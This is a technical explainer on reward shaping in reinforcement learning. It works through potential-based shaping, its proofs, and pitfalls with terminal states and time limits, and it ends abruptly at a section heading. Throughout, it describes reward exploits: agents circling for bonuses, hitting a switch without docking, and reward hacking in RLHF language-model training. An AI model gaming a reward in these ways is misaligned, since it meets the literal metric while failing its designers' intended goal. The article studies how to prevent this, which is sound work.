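# Which Reward Exploits Can Be Neutralized by Shaping and Which Cannot

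## What are reward shaping and reward exploits?

Reward shaping is an old and common technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The programmer adds extra rewards on the way to a goal, so that the learner gets feedback before it first reaches the goal. However, learners often find a way to collect the extra rewards without doing the task. In a well-known 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist did this by riding in circles.

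Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that provably cannot cause this trouble. Each state gets a number, and the extra reward is the discounted change in that number from one state to the next. Adding this reward leaves the original ranking of behaviors unchanged, so it also cannot displace a cheat that the original reward already ranks first.

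### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a charging dock in cell 5. The robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is the cell it stands in, and in each state it has two *actions*, left and right. If it moves left from cell 0, it hits a wall and stays in place. A *transition* is one move from state s, by action a, to the next state s'. After every transition the agent receives a number, the *reward* R, which here is 1 for entering the dock and 0 otherwise. The dock is a *terminal state*, so arriving there ends the attempt, or *episode*.

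The setup is a Markov decision process if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, sets out the formalism.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the dock gets its single reward on the fifth step, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. A robot that wastes two steps on the way gets 0.9⁶, or about 0.531. So discounting favors faster routes even though R has no term for speed. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that an agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps here.

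A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the return to expect when starting in state s and following that policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect when taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. An *optimal policy* is one whose value no other policy beats in any state. In the corridor it is "always go right", and its action values look like this:

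| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q for going right | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Q for going left | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 |

The top row is also V, since the optimal policy always goes right. An agent that had this table would not need to plan, because in each cell it could take the action with the larger number. Many learning algorithms estimate such a table from experience. The expected returns also rank all policies, from "always go right" at the top to "always go left", which earns nothing, at the bottom. Shaping may or may not change this *policy ordering*.

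### Why a reward at the goal alone is slow to learn from

At the start of training the robot has no table. It moves mostly at random, and until it first reaches the dock every reward is zero, so nothing in its experience distinguishes left from right. After the first success, a simple learner that updates one transition at a time raises only its estimate for going right from cell 4. On the next successful run the estimate for cell 3 rises, because cell 4 now has a higher estimate, and then the one for cell 2 rises on the run after that. It takes five successful runs for the estimate for cell 0 to rise.

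A coin-tossing robot finds the dock five cells away in 30 steps on average. Now suppose the dock is 20 cells away and the floor slopes, so that any step left slides the robot all the way back to cell 0. The robot then needs 20 right moves in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, describe purely random exploration as taking exponentially long in general. Better exploration strategies help a great deal, but they point out that even the best general-purpose strategy must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, and real tasks have far too many states for that.

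Delayed rewards also make learning harder, because the later a reward arrives, the more decisions lie between it and the one that deserves the credit. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the *reward horizon*, which is roughly how many decisions ahead an agent must look before the feedback reliably shows which first action is best. They built a simple learning algorithm for which the amount of experience required grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. They argue that shaping works by shortening the horizon.

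In the corridor, the robot at cell 0 must look five steps ahead to see any difference in reward between going right and going left. If the designer adds a *shaping reward* F of 0.1 for every step toward the dock, the robot sees the difference after one step. F encodes the designer's knowledge of where the dock is. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the same gain with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle. A good shaping term lets the agent ignore one half of the maze, which it would otherwise have to search.

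In their chapter, Sutton and Barto advise against using the reward to give the agent hints about how to do a task. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, since otherwise it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. In their view, the reward should convey what the designer wants done, and hints about how to do it belong elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial value estimates. Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners nonetheless routinely put hints into the reward, and rarely use the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues proved safe.

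*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which the agent trains on R + F but is evaluated on R alone. R is the *task reward*, and F is an extra reward added to help the agent learn. This scoring rule keeps shaping from simply changing the task. It also raises the questions of whether a policy that is best for R + F remains best for R, and whether R + F is actually easier to learn from. According to Bahrpeyma, the first question is much better understood in theory than the second.

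### Two origins of an exploit

A *reward exploit*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behavior that earns high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and reports that around 60 examples had been collected at the time. Formal definitions exist, but the informal one is enough to start. The learning algorithm has usually worked correctly, maximizing the reward as it was written.

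For the purposes of shaping, what matters is which reward the exploit comes from. Here is one of each kind, both in the corridor.

- The designer raises the bonus for each step toward the dock to 0.5, and the robot shuttles between cells 3 and 4 forever.
- The task reward depends on a contact switch on the dock, and the robot brushes the switch without plugging itself in.

The robot shuttles because of the bonus F. From cell 4, entering the dock earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and ends the episode, while stepping back and forth forever earns about 2.37. Under R alone, docking earns 1 and shuttling earns 0, so the bonus reverses the ranking. Anyone who scores the trained robot on R will notice the problem immediately, because the score is zero. The smaller bonus of 0.1 would not have reversed the ranking, so the damage here depends on a number that the designer probably chose by feel.

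The switch allows an exploit even without a shaping reward, so the designer can't fix it by removing one. The designer wants a charged battery, which is the *intended objective*. R is a *proxy reward* because it only stands in for that objective. Suppose that lining up with the charging pins before making contact takes one extra step. From cell 4, brushing the switch then earns 1, and docking properly earns 0.9. If the designer now adds an F that provably preserves the ranking under R, brushing the switch still ranks above docking properly, as the guarantee requires.

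Scoring the robot on R does not reveal this exploit either, because the robot gets the maximum score, so somebody has to check the battery. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the switch, a drone rewarded for covering users hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low.

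Krakovna and colleagues describe two real examples. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the aim was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In a Lego-stacking task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They trace the boat's behavior to badly designed shaping and the flipped block to a misspecified outcome.

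Some shaping exploits don't involve a loop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favor long episodes. It also notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone avoids this accumulation but can still change which path earns the most reward. For example, a corridor robot in cell 3, with a one-time bonus of 0.5 waiting in cell 2, earns more by going back for the bonus first (1.229) than by going straight to the dock (0.9). It still reaches the dock, only two steps late.

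Another common way to sort exploits is by whether they come from flaws in the reward signal or gaps in the environment, such as simulator bugs that let an agent bypass the challenge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes this distinction but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction helps in deciding whether to rewrite the reward or fix the simulator. It does not determine whether shaping can help, because a bug can inflate the task reward as easily as a bonus.

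The line between R and F is also partly the designer's choice. If the designer had written the 0.5 step bonus into the task reward from the start, shuttling would be the optimal policy for the task itself, and no ranking-preserving addition could change that. The robot would behave identically whether the bonus was in R or in F, but only with the bonus in F would there be a separate R, without the bonus, to go back to.

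### Three things called "shaping"

The term "reward shaping" is now used for more than adding a term to the reward. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on training several agents at once, defines it as altering the original reward "either by replacing the original reward or augmenting it". Other authors use it for transforming the reward's scale. Of these operations, the theorem of Ng and colleagues covers only adding a term.

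*Adding* means training on R + F, as in the corridor. This sum still contains the full task reward R, so we can ask whether R + F ranks policies the same way R does.

*Transforming the scale* means passing the reward through some function. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless because it scales every return by the same factor. The abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* mentions positive linear transformations as already familiar from utility theory, and presents the potential-based term as a further change that a designer may add. Two exercises in Sutton and Barto cover adding a constant to every reward. This shifts all values equally in a task that never ends, but it can change which behavior is best in a task that does. If the corridor robot gets an extra 0.2 per step, for example, wandering forever is worth 2, while entering the dock from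 cell 4 is worth 1.2.

Curved transformations of the reward can change which policy ranks higher. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies the training of language models against a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of a human judge. Its method subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1, so extreme scores bring hardly any extra reward. The sigmoid preserves the order of individual scores but can reverse the order of averages. For example, a policy that always scores 2 above the reference has a lower average than one that scores 0 or 5 above it with equal chance (2 against 2.5), but a higher average after the sigmoid (0.88 against 0.75).

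This operation can therefore change the policy ordering, which Fu and colleagues accept because they distrust the reward model's own ranking. In one of their experiments, a small model trained on the raw scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against its own starting point. With the sigmoid, the win rate was 70.8%. The claim that shaping mitigates reward hacking is consistent with the claim that shaping cannot remove an exploit the task reward favors, because the first uses "shaping" to include operations like this one, which aren't guaranteed to preserve the policy ordering, and the second does not.

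*Replacing* means discarding R and training on something else, such as a learned reward model or a reward program that a language model wrote. Theorems about how an added term affects R's ranking then don't apply.

Bahrpeyma draws a similar boundary but uses somewhat different categories. There, "reward shaping" means only adding a term to the task reward. It excludes replacing the reward, redistributing or relabeling it (for example, spreading one final score over the steps that led to it), and steering the learner by other means without changing the reward. The standard guarantees apply directly only to the additive case. Bahrpeyma notes that for a replacement reward, preserving the original task's optimal policies is not even a defined property unless some explicit construction relates the replacement to the original.

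## Why does a progress bonus send agents in circles, and how does a potential stop it?

Reward shaping takes its name from animal training. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of lecture notes, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in the 1930s taught animals complex behavior by guiding them through simple steps. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a trainer teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. A dog that kept walking in and out of the closet for treats would soon stop getting them, because the trainer keeps changing which behavior earns a treat. Parr questions whether anyone could practically do this with a robot. A designer usually sets the bonus once, and the agent can keep collecting it throughout training.

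### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. The goal was 1,000 meters from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), so a beginner that keeps falling over has almost no chance of reaching it by luck. In their first experiments they therefore rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal, but they did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. They wrote that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", as quoted in Toryn Klassen's 2016 slides on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

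On each lap, the cyclist collects the bonus while riding toward the goal and loses nothing while riding back. Each lap includes 40 to 100 meters of riding toward the goal, so 10 to 25 laps include as much as the whole trip, and the cyclist can keep circling after that. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that Randløv and Alstrøm tuned their shaping function by hand to balance staying upright against steering the right way.

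Parr tells the bicycle story with a bonus for staying balanced. In that version, the cyclist circles because the balance rewards add up to more than the goal is worth, and because turning toward the goal risks a fall. The passage from the 1998 paper points to the bonus for direction instead. Either bonus could produce circles, since an agent can collect either one without limit.

The second founding case is a soccer robot that Ng and colleagues reported in 1999. Its designers wanted it to score goals, but beginners rarely score, so they added a reward for getting to the ball. The robot stayed beside the ball and vibrated, touching it repeatedly. According to Parr, the accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighed the reward for scoring, and the robot never tried to score.

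A designer might respond by making the bonus smaller. Parr notes that this could work but is tricky in practice. Ng and colleagues traced these "bugs" to the form of the bonus, and a small example shows why the form matters.

### Laps around a ring

Four states, s1 to s4, form a ring, and the agent starts in s1. It can move forward one state at a time to s4, where it can either return to s1 or enter the goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Every step also gives a reward of −1, so the net reward for entering the goal is 99. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Klassen's slides use a similar ring without discounting.

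Under the task reward alone, the agent should go to the goal. That route gives rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 99, for a return of about 93. Endless laps give −1 per step, for a return of −100.

Now the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three forward moves. The step from s4 back to s1 gets no bonus or penalty, just as the cyclist was not penalized for riding away. The route to the goal gives rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 99, worth about 102 after discounting. A lap gives 2, 2, 2 and −1, worth 4.97 after discounting. Each further lap is worth 0.99⁴ times the one before, so endless laps are worth 4.97 / (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 126. Because this is more than the route to the goal is worth, an agent that learns perfectly will never enter the goal.

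As in the corridor, a small enough bonus would do no harm. At 2.5 per forward move, laps would be worth about 88 and the goal about 101. Laps become worth more than the goal once the bonus exceeds about 2.67. The designer could find that threshold only by calculating the value of both policies, and in a realistic task the agent has to learn those values.

The potential-based alternative starts from a number for each state. Let the potential Φ be 0 in s1, 3 in s2, 6 in s3 and 9 in s4, and let it be 0 at the goal, as it must be in any terminal state. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is

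F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The three forward moves now earn bonuses of 2.97, 2.94 and 2.91, almost the same as before. The difference comes at s4. Returning to s1 brings a shaping reward of 0 − 9 = −9, and so does entering the goal. After discounting, the bonuses along the way add up to 2.97 + 2.91 + 2.85 = 8.73, and the charge of 9, discounted by three steps, is also 8.73. Shaping thus adds nothing to either route, and the original returns come back:

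| Reward, starting in s1 | Endless laps | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −100 | 93 |
| Plus 3 for each forward move | 126 | 102 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | −100 | 93 |

The agent still gets early feedback, since moving from s1 to s2 brings +1.97 instead of −1. In effect, it gains a bonus on the way to s4 and loses it when it leaves, whichever way it goes.

### Telescoping

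The cancellation in the ring does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose an agent passes through four states a, b, c and d. The shaping rewards for its three moves, each discounted according to when it arrives, are:

- γΦ(b) − Φ(a)
- γ²Φ(c) − γΦ(b)
- γ³Φ(d) − γ²Φ(c)

In the sum, γΦ(b) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(c). What remains is γ³Φ(d) − Φ(a). The factor γ in the definition of F is there to make these terms match, because each intermediate state counts first as the next state and then, one step later, as the current one. This cancellation is called *telescoping*. For any path of T steps from a state s₀ to a state s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

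γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path ends in a terminal state, where the potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true if the path never ends, because γᵀ shrinks toward zero. So shaping changes the return of every complete path from s₀ by the same amount. Even if chance affects which path the agent takes, the expected return from s₀ changes by that amount too. The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return equally and leaves the ordering of policies the same.

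This proves the sufficiency half of the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which says that a potential-based shaping reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof makes no assumptions about how the environment responds to actions or how the agent picks them. The original theorem concerns policies that depend on the full state, but because telescoping holds for each path separately, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, extend the guarantee to agents that see only a small area around themselves.

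In the infinite case, the potential must stay within fixed limits, as it always does in a task with finitely many states. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows what can go wrong otherwise, using an agent that starts at 0 on an endless number line and walks off in one direction or the other. Suppose each step to the right earns a bonus of 1 and each step to the left earns nothing. This bonus has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) if position n on the right has potential (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹)/γⁿ and every position on the left has potential zero. But the potential on the right grows so fast that γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent goes right for the bonus alone.

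Jenner and colleagues also explain the name. In physics, the energy needed to lift an object against gravity depends only on its starting and ending heights, not on its path. A force field with this property is called *conservative* and is the gradient of a potential. Jenner and colleagues build a version of calculus with discounting in which F is the gradient of Φ and the return is a line integral. Telescoping is then the counterpart of the fundamental theorem of calculus.

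### The same result from the Bellman equation

Klassen's slides prove the theorem by another route, which works with action values instead of paths. The *Bellman equation* expresses the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s', a') ]

Here Q* is the action value under an optimal policy, E averages over the states s' that may come next, and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s') and take it away again, which changes nothing:

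Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

The middle terms are the shaping reward F. If Q' stands for Q* − Φ, the equation becomes

Q'(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q'(s', a') ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one solution, so Q' gives the optimal action values of the shaped task, which are the original values minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

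The argument does not need the agent to act optimally. Take any policy π and replace the maximum with an average over the actions that π takes. The same subtraction then gives

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where V is the value of π under the task reward and V' its value under the shaped reward. *Reward Shaping* reaches the same identity by working backward from the end of a task of fixed length. It holds at the last step by construction, and if it holds at one step, it also holds at the step before. In the ring, the identity looks like this:

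| State | Φ | Goal: V | Goal: V' | Laps: V | Laps: V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 93.09 | 93.09 | −100 | −100 |
| s2 | 3 | 95.04 | 92.04 | −100 | −103 |
| s3 | 6 | 97.01 | 91.01 | −100 | −106 |
| s4 | 9 | 99.00 | 90.00 | −100 | −109 |

In every row, both policies lose exactly Φ, so the gap between them is the same with and without shaping. This result goes beyond the theorem, which concerns only optimal policies. It is useful because training usually stops short of the optimum, and a policy within 1 point of the best under R + F is also within 1 point of the best under R.

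The identity also suggests which potential to choose. If Φ equals the optimal value function V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero. In the ring, the potentials are then 93.09, 95.04, 97.01 and 99. Every correct move earns 0, and the wrong turn from s4 to s1 immediately earns −7.84, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Nobody has V* before training, but a designer can often guess its shape.

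Klassen's slides describe two such guesses from the 1999 experiments. In the first task, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of -1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An attempt to move toward the goal makes roughly 0.8 units of progress, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In the second task, the agent must also pick up numbered flags in order. The potential now depends on how many flags the agent holds, and the state includes that number. Collecting a flag raises the potential, but the agent keeps the flag, so it can't collect the same gain twice.

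A similar potential would have worked for the soccer robot. Suppose the potential is c while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. The shaping reward is then γc for reaching the ball and −c for losing contact, so the robot no longer gains anything by touching the ball repeatedly.

The sufficiency half of the 1999 theorem had a precursor in operations research. Porteus (1975), in *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, studied ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. The purpose was to speed up computation, and no learning agent was involved. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with a similar result, and Ng and colleagues with re-establishing it and adding a partial converse.

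### What a loop is worth

A potential does not make every step of a loop unprofitable. In the ring, three of the four steps in a lap earn a bonus. The guarantee concerns the sum. If a path returns to its starting state s₀ after L steps, then s_T is s₀ again, and the telescoped sum becomes

(γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping rewards around a cycle sum to exactly zero. Parr starts from the intuition that making these rewards cancel around every cycle prevents circling.

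With discounting, the sum is slightly negative when Φ(s₀) is positive. An example is the corridor robot that shuttled between cells 3 and 4 for a bonus of 0.5 per step toward the dock, now with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to half the cell number, but zero at the dock. From cell 4, where Φ is 2, a step back earns −0.65 and the return step earns 0.3. After discounting, the round trip earns −0.38, which is (0.81 − 1) × 2. Shuttling forever earns −2 in total. Docking also earns a total shaping reward of −2, which lowers its return from 1 to −1. Docking still beats shuttling by 1, as it did before any bonus.

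When the potential is negative, every loop earns a small positive sum of shaping rewards, but no policy gains by looping. Suppose the designer of the ring uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which gives −9, −6, −3 and 0 for s1 to s4. A lap from s1 then earns about 0.35 in shaping rewards, and endless laps earn 9. Going straight to the goal also earns 9. If the agent does one lap first, it earns 0.35 for the lap but delays the 9 by four steps, which reduces its value by the same amount, to 8.65, so the total is again 9.

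The bonus of 3 in the ring is closely related to the potential that repairs it. It equals

max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s))

for the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. In other words, it pays for every rise in potential and ignores every fall. Around any loop, the rises and falls must be equal, because the agent ends where it began. A one-sided bonus therefore pays half of the total movement up and down, and this is positive for every loop on which the potential changes at all. In the ring the total movement is 3 + 3 + 3 + 9 = 18, and a lap pays 9 before discounting.

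Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate this for a grid world where the agent must turn before it can reverse, so stepping to a neighboring cell and back takes six actions. With a one-sided bonus based on straight-line distance, repeating this loop forever earns about 2.0, the same order as the return for reaching the goal. The agent did not learn the task in any of their 20 training runs with such a bonus.

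### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The theorem of Ng and colleagues also has a *necessary* half. Unless one assumes more about the environment, a shaping reward that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy look best. For each such bonus, in Parr's wording, "there will exist an MDP", meaning a combination of dynamics and task reward, in which the bonus changes the optimal policy. In other tasks the same bonus may be harmless, as the bonus of 2.5 was in the ring.

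The proof goes roughly as follows. Take any shaping reward F and a state z in which the agent can stay forever. For each state u, let Φ(u) be the negative of the total discounted shaping reward for going straight from u to z and staying there. If F has the potential form, this Φ generates it. If it does not, F differs from γΦ(v) − Φ(u) for some move from u to v, so going from u to z by way of v earns a different discounted total of shaping rewards than going there directly.

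We can build a world in which the agent at u has exactly these two routes, whose shaping totals differ by d. We can then choose a task reward R that makes the route with the lower shaping total better by d/2. Under R + F, that route is worse by d/2, so the shaping reward has reversed the ranking.

The construction works because its author can choose the task reward last. However small the difference d is, some task reward favors the right route by less than d. The ring has the same structure, but its task reward is fixed and favors the goal over laps by about 193. A bonus of 3 favors laps by about 217, which reverses the ranking, while a bonus of 2.5 favors them by only 181, which does not. A designer who keeps a bonus small therefore relies on the task reward to separate good policies from bad ones by a wide enough margin. With a potential, the difference is zero, so the ranking is preserved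 however narrow that margin is.

A weakness of the original proof is that it allows any dynamics, including ones in which the agent can jump from any state to any other. A designer usually knows more than that, for example that a robot can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge often doesn't make more kinds of bonus safe. They let the designer rule out certain transitions in advance, and require only that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them. A typical case is a grid whose layout of walls is unknown. Under these conditions, a shaping reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment the designer hasn't ruled out must still come from a bounded potential.

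Some condition of this kind is necessary, because if the agent can't influence where it goes, all policies are equally good and no bonus can do any damage.

Their work also gives a way to check whether a bonus is potential-based without knowing the potential. Under potential-based shaping, any two routes of two steps that share a start state and an end state must earn the same discounted sum of bonuses. A progress bonus fails this test if the agent can wait in place, because it rewards stepping toward the goal and back but not waiting twice. Jenner and colleagues prove that a bonus that passes all such comparisons is potential-based, provided that any two first moves from a state can lead to a common state one step later, as in a grid where the agent can undo every move.

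They leave open whether even weaker assumptions would be enough. If a designer knows a particular environment and its task reward completely, other bonuses can certainly be safe, and anyone can check this for a ring of four states. To check it for the bicycle, Randløv and Alstrøm would have had to know in advance how much a successful ride was worth compared with every possible way of circling.

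## Which mistakes in applying a potential bring the exploit back?

Potential-based shaping works because the agent later loses every bonus it gains. In the ring, it gained a bonus on the way to s4 and lost it on leaving. Several easy mistakes let an agent keep all or part of a bonus, and the old exploits then return even though the designer started from a proper potential.

### Endings that keep a potential

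Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when an episode stops. Over N steps, the discounted shaping rewards telescope to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can't change where it starts, but they can change where it ends, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can favor one policy over another. Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with potential 0 can enter either of two terminal states:

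| Terminal state | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward for entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ |
| g2 | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should choose g2, but with shaping, g1 gives the higher return whenever 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, that is, when γ is above 10/99 (about 0.101). Practical discount factors are nearly always larger than that. At γ = 0.99, the agent gets 990 for ending in g1, which is worthless, and 109.9 for ending in g2.

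The guarantee fails here even though the formula for F is correct. Theorists often treat a terminal state as one that the agent enters and never leaves. At γ = 0.99, each further step in g1 would then bring a shaping reward of 990 − 1000 = −10. After discounting, these penalties would add up to −990 and cancel the bonus of 990 for entering. A training program stops the episode on arrival, so the agent gets the bonus without the penalties.

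Grześ's rule sets Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever an episode stops. Entering g1 then brings 0 and entering g2 brings 100, as in the original task. If a state ends some episodes but not others, it needs a potential of zero only in the episodes that end there. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns its potential from data, the designer has to impose the rule explicitly, because the learned potential won't necessarily satisfy it.

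In a 2010 thesis, Grześ had proposed a different fix: giving no shaping reward on the last step. This only moves the leftover term back by one step, to γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}). Suppose the agent reaches g1 through a state p1 with potential 1000, and g2 through a state p2 with potential 10. The route through p1 brings 1000γ in shaping reward, and nothing later subtracts it. The route through p2 brings 10γ in shaping reward and 100γ in task reward, so the agent again picks the wrong ending. If the last step is shaped and the terminal potentials are zero, that step subtracts 1000 in p1 or 10 in p2. The totals are then 0 and 100γ, the same as without shaping.

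Giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential is safe only in special cases. In Klassen's slides on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the goal of the ring has a potential of 9, which is harmless because the task has a single goal and no discounting. Grześ shows that without discounting, any constant shared by all goals is harmless, provided the agent always reaches one of them. With discounting, a positive constant favors early arrival. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the agent can reach a goal worth 1 in one step or a goal worth 10 in ten steps. The distant goal has the higher discounted return, 3.87 against 1. If both goals have a potential of 10, the leftover term raises the return of the near goal to 10 and that of the distant goal to only 7.36.

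The same rule explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to every reward amounts to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), except at terminal states. The corridor robot got an extra 0.2 per step at γ = 0.9, so its constant potential is −2. Since the dock must have a potential of 0, the correct shaping reward for entering it is 2, not 0.2. Docking from cell 4 is then worth 3 and wandering forever is worth 2, which is the same gap of 1 as in the original task.

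Setting the final potential to zero has two drawbacks. When potentials are negative, it gives the agent a bonus for entering any terminal state, even a bad one, as *Reward Machines* (2020) points out, and this can cause extra deaths early in training. It also gives no credit for near misses. If the only task reward is at the goal, then every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether it ended one step away or fifty. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore leaves terminal potentials in place, which speeds up learning but may change the optimal policy. A designer who does this loses the protection against exploits and has to check the trained agent on the task reward alone.

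The leftover term is useful in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and plans inside it. R-max assumes that any action it has not tried often enough in a given state leads to an imaginary state of maximum value. Its planned paths end at these unknown states, so shaping would have no effect on exploration if their potentials were all zero. Grześ proves that unknown states can have any non-negative potential without undermining the optimism that R-max's guarantees depend on, provided that the known terminal states keep a potential of zero.

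### Time limits

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Suppose a robot stands in state B, which has a potential of 10, next to a goal with a reward of 5, and γ = 0.99. If it enters the goal, its return is 5 − 10 = −5. If it waits in B until a 20-step limit stops the episode, and B keeps its potential, its return is 0.99²⁰ × 10 − 10, or about −1.8. The robot therefore does better by waiting, although waiting earns no task reward. This holds for any limit up to 68 steps. With a longer limit, the discounted potential at the end is less than 5, so entering the goal is better.

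Sources differ on whether the potential must be zero when an episode runs out of time. Grześ counts any state where an episode stops as terminal, so its potential must be zero, and Müller and Kudenko agree. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero only at the goal and in lava, and compute it as usual when time runs out. In their experiments the limit is 324 steps and γ is 0.99, so the discounted potential left in the return is at most about 4% of the largest potential. The gap between two policies' returns can change by at most twice that. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes this leftover as a bias that comes with a finite horizon.

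Asking what the time limit is for resolves much of the disagreement. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that really end at the limit from tasks that would continue, where the limit only serves to restart training from varied situations. They argue that if the task really ends, the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit is only a training device, the algorithm should *bootstrap*, meaning it adds its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards the agent would have collected afterward.

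An experiment on a small grid illustrates this. The grid has one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, with a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. An ordinary agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time. An agent that observes the remaining time stays put when there is too little left to reach a goal. An agent that bootstraps at the limit learns to go for the most rewarding goal, which is right if the limit isn't part of the task. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot trained with bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the same kind of robot could observe the remaining time and the deadline was real, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance.

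For a potential, the consequences are as follows. If the task really ends at the limit, the final potential must be zero, as Grześ requires. The potential then depends on time as well as on the state, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes, since the same cell has its usual value in mid-episode and zero at the end. If the algorithm bootstraps, the potential should stay as it is. Shaping lowers the value of the last state s' from V(s') to V(s') − Φ(s'), so the learning target for the last step is

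R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(V(s') − Φ(s')) = R + γV(s') − Φ(s)

If the algorithm bootstraps correctly at the limit, the final potential cancels without any special rule, and setting it to zero in the shaping reward would put the target off by γΦ(s'). Khabibullaev and Dandekar's treatment therefore suits such an algorithm, and they list correct bootstrapping among the conditions under which shaped and unshaped learning signals match exactly. The mistake is to use a nonzero final potential without bootstrapping, which made the robot in B wait.

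### A missing or mismatched discount

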